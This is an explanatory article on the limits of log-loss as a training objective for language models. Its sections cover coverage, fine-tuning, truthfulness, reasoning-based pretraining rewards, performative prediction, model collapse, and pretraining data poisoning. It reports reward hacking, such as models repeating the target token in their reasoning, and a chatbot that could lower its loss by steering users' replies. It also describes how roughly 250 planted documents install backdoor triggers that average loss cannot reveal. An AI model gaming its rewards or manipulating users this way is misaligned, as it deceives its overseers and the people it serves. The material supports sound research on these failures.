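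The training signal for correcting the error is also weak. An improvement of 0.001 nats on one token in a hundred lowers the average loss by 0.00001 nats, twice as much as fixing the rare context completely. If a network has room for only one of these changes, the first lowers the loss more.

This is a reasonable choice for the matching goal, since the rare context hardly affects the overall match, but it can be a bad one for the deployment goal. If a company uses the model for specialised work where such contexts make up a tenth of the tokens, the same error adds 0.5 nats to the average loss on that work. The model can also end up in rare contexts by generating odd tokens itself.

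Better training often improves a model's predictions in both common and rare contexts. But the average loss can also fall if the model gets better in common contexts and worse in rare ones.

### When coverage gets worse

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a case. The paper considers what happens after pretraining, when a developer draws many answers from a model and keeps the best, or uses reinforcement learning to make good answers more common. Neither method is likely to work if the pretrained model almost never produces a good answer.

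They therefore measure coverage, which compares the model's probability for a complete answer with its probability in the data distribution:

Cov_N = P(data probability ÷ model probability ≥ N)

The probability is over prompts and answers drawn from the data distribution, so Cov_N is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than they are in the data. A lower value is better. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio. A few answers with very large ratios may barely change that average, but Cov_N counts them.

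Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path through a layered graph. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data gave only one as the answer. In 90% of the graphs, that path took even-numbered nodes in even layers and odd-numbered nodes in odd layers wherever it had a choice. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. The researchers hid the type of graph in a calculation over many nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn in this stage of training.

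The KL divergence fell throughout training. Coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both types about equally well, and then got worse as the model concentrated on the common type. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model knows the two candidate paths but can't tell which type of graph it has. It can give each path a probability of 0.5, or it can give 0.9 to the path that is usually right and 0.1 to the other:

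| | Model with 0.5 and 0.5 | Model with 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Cov_4 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Chance of the right path in one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Chance of the right path in eight attempts | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The model with the lower divergence is much better for a user who wants one answer, but worse for a developer who samples eight answers and can check which is right, because on the rare graphs it doesn't produce the right path often enough. In the experiment, too, coverage and KL divergence predicted success about equally well for small numbers of attempts, but coverage predicted it better for large numbers.

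Log-loss still ranked the models correctly by KL divergence, so it did not fail as a proxy for the matching goal. It failed as a proxy for success over many attempts, which is one version of usefulness. This also happened well short of the floor. At the floor, every ratio is 1 and coverage is perfect, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit that holds on the way there, for N above e:

Cov_N ≤ KL divergence ÷ (ln N − 1)

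If the divergence over a whole answer is 2 nats, at most about 34% of answers can be a thousand times too rare. But at 20 nats, as in the example of a 1,000-token text, the limit is above 100% and is therefore useless to a developer.

Despite this, Chen and colleagues argue that minimising log-loss tends to produce good coverage. Suppose the model gives an answer in the training set at most a thousandth of its true probability. Its loss on that answer is then at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, higher than under the true probabilities. A model with many such answers would have to compensate with a lower loss than the true probabilities give on the other answers, and Chen and colleagues prove that the scope for doing so shrinks as the training set grows. The model with the lowest training loss therefore can't have many of them. This guarantee doesn't directly depend on the length of the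 answers, unlike the usual guarantees for KL divergence.

The loss can even exaggerate a problem when an event is rare. If something happens in one record out of 10,000, a corpus of 1,000 records will probably contain no example, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will then give the event a probability of zero. Its expected loss on new records is infinite, even though it covers all but one record in 10,000. In another set of graph experiments, where some of the graphs were too hard to learn, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length while coverage stayed about the same.

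The guarantee requires that some available model matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the lowest training loss. Neither condition strictly holds in practice, and in the task where coverage got worse, the model never learned to tell the two types of graph apart. For gradient descent with a single pass over the data, Chen and colleagues could analyse only a simplified model with fixed features. Its coverage could get worse on long texts, but limiting the size of each update prevented this. A developer who cares about success over many attempts could also use a test of coverage to choose among saved copies of the weights. In the graph task, a tournament between the copies selected better ones for this purpose than choosing by lowest KL divergence.

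### Models that are harder to fine-tune

A lower loss can also make a model less useful if developers later change its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before any further training, the later copies did better on every task tested.

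They then trained each copy to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The last stretch of pretraining had improved the original model but worsened the instruction-trained version, which is the one people would use.

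The saved copies came from one training run with a changing learning rate, which might have affected the comparison. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, with a separate complete run for each amount of text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model was trained on, the more this noise raised its perplexity. As the amount of text increased, the perplexity after adding noise fell at first, because the gain from extra pretraining outweighed the added sensitivity, and rose once it no longer did. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

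Springer and colleagues suggest one reason, using a simple mathematical model of a linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If a new feature has strength s, the loss after adding noise changes by at least (c − s) × s, where c grows with the amount of noise. Strong features are worth learning despite the noise, but once s falls below c, each further feature raises the loss after noise. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.05, for example, that loss rises by at least 0.0025, even though the loss without noise falls.

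The pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities that the current weights produce, so it doesn't measure how those probabilities would change if someone altered the weights. A developer can reduce the damage from fine-tuning by making smaller updates, but in some of the experiments the model then learned the new task less well.

It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, against 3,000 for the smaller model, so the decline might still appear with more text. The decline also appears to conflict with the earlier finding that, at the same loss, models trained for longer did better on later tasks. Springer and colleagues reply that this finding concerned models whose loss had levelled off, which rarely happens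 in pretraining on web text.

### Better prediction and truth

Some people once expected that a model whose pretraining loss reached the entropy floor would know almost everything. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a system able to predict everything would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts, because it could learn the structure of the world that all their texts together imply.

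A person recording the noon temperature only has to read the thermometer, but a model predicting the next word of that record has to work out the temperature from earlier readings. Similarly, to predict the report of an experiment well, the model may need to anticipate a result that surprised the researcher who wrote it. A good predictor could therefore know things that no single writer knew.

But the model's output is still a prediction of what comes next in a text. If someone begins a sentence with "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", they will probably go on to say that nobody has found one, or make a false claim. A model that had somehow worked out a cure would have a higher expected loss if it predicted that cure, because people don't write it. Presenting the text as a medical textbook from 2050 doesn't solve the problem, since nearly all existing text of that kind is fiction or speculation.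 Training on questions and answers makes the model imitate a different writer, who doesn't know the cure either.

Up to a point, lower loss and greater accuracy go together. Suppose people complete "17 × 24 =" with the correct answer, 408, 98% of the time and with the same wrong answer otherwise. A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.90 and the wrong answer the rest has an expected loss of 0.149 nats. Raising the probability of 408 to 0.98 lowers the loss to 0.098 and makes the model more accurate. Raising it to 0.999 makes the model more accurate still, but increases the loss to 0.139. Further training would then lower the loss by teaching the model to make the mistake as often as people do.

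A partly trained model could therefore be more truthful than a perfect predictor, because it might learn the general rule of multiplication before it learns where people get it wrong. Nobody has shown that current models are near the point where this matters. It would matter most where mistakes are common, as with the goldfish. The text may also leave many questions open, because several explanations of the world can fit the same observations equally well. Even a perfect predictor would then remain uncertain about questions a scientist could test by experiment.

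It is still unknown how much unstated knowledge a model could draw from its corpus, or how much of it a user could get out. Either way, lowering the loss stops helping before the model is fully truthful, which is an extremal failure for the usefulness goal. Minimizing log-loss ends at the data distribution, where the model's answers would be right exactly as often as the corresponding text, whereas optimizing against a reward model would lower the gold score without limit if Gao and colleagues' formulas held indefinitely.

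## Can the loss be lowered by changing the text instead of the model?

The population loss is the entropy floor plus the excess loss. No setting of the weights can change the floor, because it depends only on the text. But someone who can change the text can lower the floor, which lowers the loss even if the model matches the data distribution no better than before. This would be causal Goodhart, in which someone changes the metric without advancing the goal.

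*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a way to recognise causal failures, which go away when someone only selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of acting to raise it. In Garrabrant's example, which is close to machine learning, a person chooses between algorithms by their results on some test inputs. The choice doesn't affect how well any of the algorithms performs, so causal Goodhart can't arise.

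Gradient descent changes the weights, but on a fixed text the weights affect the loss only through the probabilities the model gives. Those probabilities also determine how well the model matches the data distribution, so gradient descent can't lower the population loss without improving that match. The loss can fall without the model becoming more useful, however. For example, a developer could add a component that raises the probability of any word already used in the document. Words tend to recur, so the loss would fall, but the model would probably be no better at answering questions.

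### What teacher forcing keeps fixed

Developers still use teacher forcing in pretraining, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the model's predictions never change the text it is scored on.

Suppose instead that the model drew the next word from its own probabilities and the program scored it on that word. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for tea, coffee and water, its expected loss would be its own entropy, 0.802 nats. Training could reduce that loss to zero by making the model certain of any one word, even "water", which it would then write every time. The formula for the loss would be the same as in pretraining, but the model would control the text.

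### Log-loss written as reinforcement learning

The most notable cases of reward hacking have come from reinforcement learning, so it may seem worrying that log-loss training can be written as a kind of reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, derive the identity in a few lines. Many reinforcement learning methods use a policy gradient, in which the model tries an action, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the action in proportion to the reward. Write p(a) for the model's probability of token a, x for the token that really came next, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the weights. Then:

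∇ ln p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x) = Σₐ p(a) × r(a) × ∇ ln p(a)

The reward r(a) is 1/p(x) if a is the real token and zero otherwise. The second step uses the identity ∇p(a) = p(a) × ∇ ln p(a). The sum on the right is an average over tokens drawn from the model's probabilities, so it is the policy gradient for an episode that lasts one token.

After "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44. It would draw "all" 44% of the time and receive a reward of 1/0.44, or about 2.27, each time, for an average reward of 1. The average would be 1 at any other probability too, so the model can't increase it. The training signal exists only because the slope is calculated with the reward held constant. Dividing by the probability removes the bias that a reward of 1 for the right token would create, since the slope would then be ∇p(x), which belongs to the score that favours exaggeration.

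Log-loss is protected from gaming by the data rather than by the form of its gradient, which many gameable rewards share. Wu and colleagues point out that the right token is "deterministically defined by the dataset", so the reward depends only on the current context and the token the model draws. The drawn token never enters the text, and in practice the program computes the gradient directly without drawing one. If the drawn token did become part of the next context, the policy gradient would also credit it with later rewards. The model could then increase its total reward by opening with something dull that made the rest easy to predict.

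To resist gaming, a score must be strictly proper as well as computed on fixed text. Wu and colleagues changed the reward to make models more or less certain. In their most successful variant, the reward for the right token grows somewhat faster than 1/p(x) as p(x), the model's probability for that token, falls. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this variant pushes the model towards about 0.709, 0.196 and 0.095, a slight exaggeration. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, perplexity reached similar low values under all their settings. The exaggerating variant also led to better results on mathematics after later reinforcement learning, so a small departure from matching the true probabilities may have made the models more useful.

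### Rewarding reasoning for its predictions

Some recent methods let a model write its reasoning before it predicts existing text, and reward it for predicting well. The target stays fixed, but the context includes words that the model wrote.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (*Reinforcement Pre-Training*, 2025) give a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, leaving out tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest held-out tokens, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting without reasoning.

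Dong and colleagues argue that such a simple rule minimises the risk of reward hacking, which they associate with learned reward models. They are right about the check itself, because no wording can get a wrong token past an exact comparison. But giving one point per correct answer again rewards exaggeration, so the model's probabilities can become far too extreme without any loss of reward. They measured how often the predicted token was right, which wouldn't reveal this overconfidence.

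Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, did measure it. Their models reasoned about a problem before answering, and the researchers compared a reward of 1 or 0 for a correct answer with a reward equal to the log-probability of the reference answer. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of mathematics problems:

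| | Before training | Reward of 1 or 0 | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the reference answer | 13.1 | 34.9 | 1.8 |
| Correct when it takes the most likely token at each step | 14.0% | 38.3% | 37.9% |
| Correct when it draws the answer at random | 11.0% | 38.6% | 25.8% |

The reward of 1 or 0 taught the model to answer correctly but made it far more confident in its wrong answers. Perplexity rose above its starting value only with this model and dataset, but in every comparison on problems with checkable answers, the log-probability reward gave much lower perplexity than the reward of 1 or 0. The log-probability reward has a drawback, because a model that leaves some probability on several plausible answers will sometimes sample a wrong one.

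Dong and colleagues also tried a reward with a large loophole. A correct token earned 1, and a wrong token earned whatever probability the model had given it. A model that was certain of "water" in every context would therefore earn a full point whatever the next word was. Yet they report that their alternative rewards generally worked about as well as the main one. Their main run lasted only 1,000 steps, so this is weak evidence about what would happen with longer training. The target was fixed here too, and the loophole came entirely from the scoring rule.

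Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward closer to log-loss. The model writes a thought c and then predicts the next token x. The reward is the improvement over a baseline that predicts without a thought:

reward = ln p(x | earlier text, c) − ln p_baseline(x | earlier text)

The earlier text and the next token come from the corpus. The thought depends only on the earlier text, so it can't contain information about which possible next token actually followed. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward is therefore the baseline's expected log-loss minus the expected log-loss with the thought. A thought raises the average reward only if it improves the prediction.

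The baseline does change, because it is a slow-moving average of the model's own past weights. The reward would also rise if the model got worse at predicting without a thought. For example, if the model gives the next token a probability of 0.5 with a thought and 0.4 without one, the reward is 0.22. If the second probability drops to 0.1, the reward rises to 1.61, although the prediction with the thought is no better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that they let the baseline lag behind the model to reduce reward hacking, and that false gains disappear as the baseline catches up.

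However, the baseline cancels out of the training rule. For each token, the model writes several thoughts, and training favours those with above-average rewards for the group. Suppose two thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. With a baseline of 0.4, their rewards are 0.22 and −0.29, and with a baseline of 0.1 they are 1.61 and 1.10. The gap is 0.51 in both cases, so the update is the same. A weaker baseline would raise the recorded reward, but the model would have no incentive to weaken it because all the thoughts are scored on the same fixed token.

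There is some evidence that this method makes models more useful. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. The method uses much more compute per token, but in a separate comparison it still did better when they gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to match the compute.

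Dong and colleagues report that models tended to hack an earlier method, which rewarded helpful reasoning, by repeating the target token in their reasoning. A model that can see only the text before the target has to guess what to write. If it writes "tea" and the next word is "coffee", its loss rises, so it is still making a prediction, though without much reasoning. If the target leaked into the reasoning, the model could score well without predicting anything.

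A reward for prediction can also fail to produce reasoning even when the model doesn't game the score. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models to predict long mathematical proofs with the log-probability reward, the Qwen model's reasoning shrank from about 225 tokens to 5, including formatting. Its perplexity matched that of a model trained directly on the proofs without reasoning. Longer reasoning was initially associated with a lower probability for the reference answer, which may have pushed the model to reason less. When the researchers forced it to keep reasoning, its performance got worse.

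*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces a judge: one model predicts the next sentence, and a second assesses whether the prediction means the same as the real text. This avoids penalising a good paraphrase, but it makes the score depend on the judge's mistakes. The researchers first compared the prediction with only the next sentence, but found this too strict because the model often wrote more than one. They then had the judge accept any prediction that matched the beginning of the next few sentences, which may favour short, safe predictions. The method still improved one 4-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 39.4% on a set of difficult science questions.

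### When a model chooses the training text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the text is no longer fixed. One model, the generator, writes short computer programs. The researchers run the programs to produce byte sequences, and a second model, the learner, trains on those sequences with ordinary log-loss.

They first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but saw that the generator could just add random bytes. Fully random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each, so the learner's loss would stay high and there would be nothing to learn. Rewarding the generator for a low loss would be no better, because it could write a single byte over and over.

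Cowsik and colleagues chose a reward that compares the update a sequence would cause in the learner's weights with the overall movement of those weights since the halfway point of the run so far. The reward is higher if the update continues that movement. Random bytes should push the weights in unrelated directions and so receive little reward. They found this reward by trying several at small scale, and their explanation of why it works is partly intuitive.

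The learner's training loss is a poor measure of progress here, because the generator keeps changing the lowest loss the learner can reach. Cowsik and colleagues instead measured loss on natural text, images, speech and DNA, none of which either model had written or trained on. This loss fell predictably with more compute. The researchers acknowledge a limited leak, because they had used the held-out loss on web text and DNA to choose their training settings. However, neither model could alter the data used to judge success.

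### How developers can change the reported loss

In ordinary pretraining, the developer can choose the text and how to divide it into tokens, but the model can't. A developer can lower the log-loss by changing either one, perhaps without noticing, even if the model hasn't improved. This is similar to a form of causal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. In their example, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the grades without anyone learning more.

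The simplest way is to change the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose model B has a lower loss per token than model A, but its tokens are shorter:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 3.0 nats | 2.6 nats |
| Average token length | 4.0 bytes | 3.2 bytes |
| Tokens in 16,000 bytes of text | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total loss on that text | 12,000 nats | 13,000 nats |
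| Loss in bits per byte | 1.08 | 1.17 |

B has a lower loss per token, but it gives the whole text a lower probability, so it is the worse predictor. Shorter tokens lower the average because the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess. Suppose a model gives "elephant" a probability of 0.05 as a single token, for a loss of 3.0 nats. If the tokeniser splits the word into "ele" and "phant", the model might give the first piece a probability of 0.051 and the second 0.98. By the chain rule, the total loss is still about 3.0 nats, but the average per token falls to 1.5.

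A developer who searched for the tokeniser with the lowest loss per token would therefore tend to choose one with very short tokens, regardless of the effect on the model. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser, avoids this problem. Dividing a loss in nats per token by the average number of bytes per token and by ln 2 converts it to bits per byte. Cowsik and colleagues used single bytes as tokens and reported their results in bits per byte, which let them use one measure for text, sound and images.

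Bits per byte can slightly overstate the loss, because the usual calculation counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens, and the model may give some probability to others. It is also unsuitable for comparing languages. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three, so the same total loss on a sentence and its translation is divided by different numbers of bytes.

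Adding easier text also lowers the reported loss, as in the earlier example with encyclopaedia articles. The loss on held-out text from the new corpus would fall in the same way, so the usual check for overfitting wouldn't show that the text had become easier. Removing pages on which an older model has a high loss has a similar effect. This may improve the corpus if the removed pages are garbled and harm it if they contain difficult mathematics, but the loss falls in both cases.

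Using a longer context can also lower the loss. Developers often cut long documents into windows, and the first tokens in each window are harder to predict because the model has little text before them to use. Suppose the average loss is 3.0 nats on the first 500 tokens of a window and 2.6 on the rest. With windows of 1,000 tokens, the average is 2.8 nats. With windows of 4,000 tokens, the same weights give an average of 2.65. Someone who supplies a long document does get better predictions, but the lower average doesn't show that one model would beat another given the same context.

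Comparing two models by their total loss on the same text, with the same context, removes all three distortions, as long as neither model was trained on that text.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Text can also change because people read a prediction and act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may lead the bank's customers to withdraw their money, making failure more likely.

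Suppose a forecast q makes the probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0.5 is self-fulfilling, because the probability is then also 0.5, and its expected log-loss is 0.693 nats. A forecast of 0.95 makes the probability 0.86, so it is inaccurate, but its expected loss is only 0.464 nats. A forecast of 0.05 has the same expected loss, since it makes the probability 0.14.

The proof that honest forecasting is best assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed as the forecast varies, but here they change with the forecast. Raising the forecast to 0.95 adds a divergence of about 0.059 nats but lowers the entropy of the outcome from 0.693 to 0.405 nats, so the expected loss falls even though the forecast doesn't match the true probability.

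*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that proper scores have this problem in general. With two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, one can design a score whose best forecasts are as close as desired to self-fulfilling ones. The paper proves this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible outcomes, so changing the scoring rule can't solve the problem for language models in general.

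Whether a model learns to exploit its influence depends on the training method. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast of 0.95 in many similar cases, records that the event happened 86% of the time, and trains the model on those records. Gradient descent treats the records as fixed and moves the forecast towards 0.86. Publishing 0.86 gives a frequency of 0.788, and publishing 0.788 gives 0.73. The forecast's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each round, so after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.55. The model's loss rises as its forecast approaches the honest value of 0.5.

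Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape, repeated retraining converges to a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data its own use produces. They also show that a stable point need not have the lowest loss. A stable point can also be undesirable. For example, if customers' behaviour made forecasts of a 5% and a 90% chance of bank failure both self-fulfilling, retraining could settle at either.

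A developer who instead publishes several different forecasts and keeps those with the lowest loss will move the other way, towards about 0.96 or 0.04. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their simple experiments, learners could begin changing their own data to score better when an outer process selected among them, even if the inner training gave them no such incentive.

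A chatbot could also lower its loss by changing what its users write. Suppose a company tests two versions on different groups of users and keeps the one that better predicts the users' replies. Version A asks open questions and has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on the replies. Version B asks yes-or-no questions and has a loss of 0.9. The company would keep B, although B may understand its users no better. Log-loss can be gamed here because each version influences the replies used to score it.

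During pretraining on an existing corpus, a model can't lower its loss by changing the text. It has no users at that stage, and its predictions can't change the next document.

### Model-written text in later corpora

Language models also affect the text used to train later models, though more slowly, because people publish model-written text and developers later collect it. If this text is easier to predict, the entropy floor of each new corpus may fall. A new model could then have a lower loss than its predecessor without predicting human writing any better.

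In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues studied an extreme version of this loop. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Later models did worse on real text. One reason is that a rare phrase may be missing from one model's text by chance, so the next model never learns it.

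In the harshest version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, model-written text replaced all the original text in each generation. When they kept 10% of the original data, they found only minor degradation. On the real web, old human text remains when new text arrives, so their result doesn't support the common reading that model-written text will inevitably ruin later models.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the more realistic case where new model-written text is added to the existing data. In a linear regression, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-generation value when the data accumulated. Small language models also collapsed when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

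*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a less reassuring result for a theoretical setting, where even a small constant share of synthetic data can prevent a larger training set from improving the model further. The two results are compatible because an error can stay below a limit without shrinking towards zero. How much either applies to a large language model depends on how well developers filter the synthetic text and how far it differs from human writing.

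Language models do influence the text that language models are trained on. Graphite, a search-marketing company, estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language articles in a sample from the web were mainly written by AI. The estimate relies on an automatic detector, which makes mistakes, and the share in a training corpus may be different. Developers also add model-written text on purpose. Wu and colleagues included about 5% synthetic data in the second stage of their training. Models can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the quality of web pages and decide which to keep.

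But a model's output can lower the next model's loss without training rewarding the first model for it. Suppose text from one model makes up 1% of the next corpus and has a loss 1 nat per token lower than the text it displaced. The next model's average loss falls by 0.01 nats per token. This happens after the first model has finished training, so it can't affect the gradients that set that model's weights, and gradient descent can't have trained the model to write predictable text for its successor's benefit.

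Selection by developers could, across generations, create an incentive for models to write easily predicted text, but common practice makes it weak. When developers compare several new designs on the same corpus, easier text lowers the loss of them all, so it gives no advantage to the design whose predecessor wrote it. The incentive is stronger if developers train and test each candidate on text from its own generator, because the candidate whose generator writes the most predictable text could then be selected. Testing every candidate on the same human-written text removes this advantage.

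The collapse experiments therefore mainly concern data quality, and they are not evidence that pretraining teaches models to manipulate their future training text. People who write web pages to influence a future model are a separate case, because they can choose text that serves their own aims.

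## Can someone with other aims exploit a correct prediction loss?

People who write web pages to influence a future model only need a developer to train on their text. They don't need to understand log-loss or care whether it rises or falls. This is a form of adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with a different goal exploits the developer's optimisation.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish problems created by the regulator's own incentive from those where the other party already had a conflicting goal. They call the first kind cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Pretraining doesn't reward writers for changing the loss, so the main concern is people who already have something to gain from doing so. A more speculative concern is that an adversary could form inside the model during training.

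### Planted documents change the target

Strict propriety gives no protection against planted documents. If they make up a share ε of the text, the data distribution becomes a mixture:

new distribution = (1 − ε) × clean text + ε × planted text

The model with the lowest expected loss is now the one that matches this mixture, so a model that learns the planted documents is correctly predicting a corrupted distribution. Held-out text from the same source will contain some planted documents too, so a model that has learned them will do better on it.

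How much planted text changes a prediction depends on how much other text covers the subject. Suppose 250 planted pages repeat a false claim. If 100,000 honest pages cover the same subject, the planted pages are about 0.25% of the total, and a model that matches the mixture will rarely make the claim. If there are only 10 honest pages, the planted ones are 96%. If the planted pages use a phrase that occurs nowhere else, they alone determine what the model should predict after it, however large the rest of the corpus is.

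*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests a case of this last kind. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of documents matters much more than the share.

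A developer couldn't detect this from the average loss. Even if learning the 250 documents lowered the loss on each of their roughly 420,000 tokens by 5 nats, the average over the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would fall by only 0.000008 nats, far less than the usual sampling error of a held-out loss.

The experiments covered only narrow behaviours. Besides gibberish, the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They did not test whether planted behaviour survives the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive clean later training, and that tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal it.

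Planted opinions seem to be less durable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text that favoured one company over a competitor in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, then checked which company the model preferred in new comparisons. At 1.3 billion parameters, a clean model chose the favoured company 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. After instruction training on clean examples, the two models with planted text chose it 53.6% and 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. Each figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so differences this small may be noise.

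Loss on clean text can reveal damage on a larger scale. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how perplexity on clean text rises with the share of corrupted training text. They prove that, under smooth conditions and starting from the best model for clean text, the damage should be proportional to the square of that share, so a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They deliberately used larger shares than targeted attacks do, so their results don't show that a developer could detect a few hundred planted documents this way.

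### Publishers who write for language models

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is a prominent suspected attempt to influence language models through published text. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls the practice "LLM grooming", but describes influencing chatbots only as a potential intent.

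It is less clear whether the network has succeeded. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that report for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, rather than successful grooming.

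This was a small study, and the chatbots could search the web while answering, so we can't tell from either study how much the models learned from Pravda pages in training. Data voids and deliberate influence are compatible explanations. Where there are only 10 honest pages, 250 planted ones make up most of the text, so a publisher would have the most influence in a data void. The paper acknowledges that someone may create such a void on purpose.

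There is better evidence that the pages are reaching archives used for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training corpora, and found 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, and developers may filter out the Pravda articles before training.

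DFRLab also tested what a large base model from Meta had memorised by giving it the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so evidently a model does not necessarily memorise archived text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test couldn't measure the network's own effect.

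Publishers can affect language models without thinking about them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, a language with relatively little text online. A model that matches this text will reflect the views of state media to the same extent.

### What filtering can do

Developers can remove suspect text before they compute any loss. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic.

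Blocking known websites is easy but incomplete. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting documents, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model tested as a classifier had an F1 score of 0.73, which combines the share of supporting documents it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Smaller language models often mistook discussion of a narrative for support of it.

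Even a classifier with a low error rate would remove a lot of honest text from a large corpus. Suppose that one page in a thousand supports a propaganda narrative, and that a filter catches 73% of these pages but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million pages, it would remove 730 of the 1,000 propaganda pages and about 20,000 others. The developer could make the filter less strict, but then more planted pages would get through.

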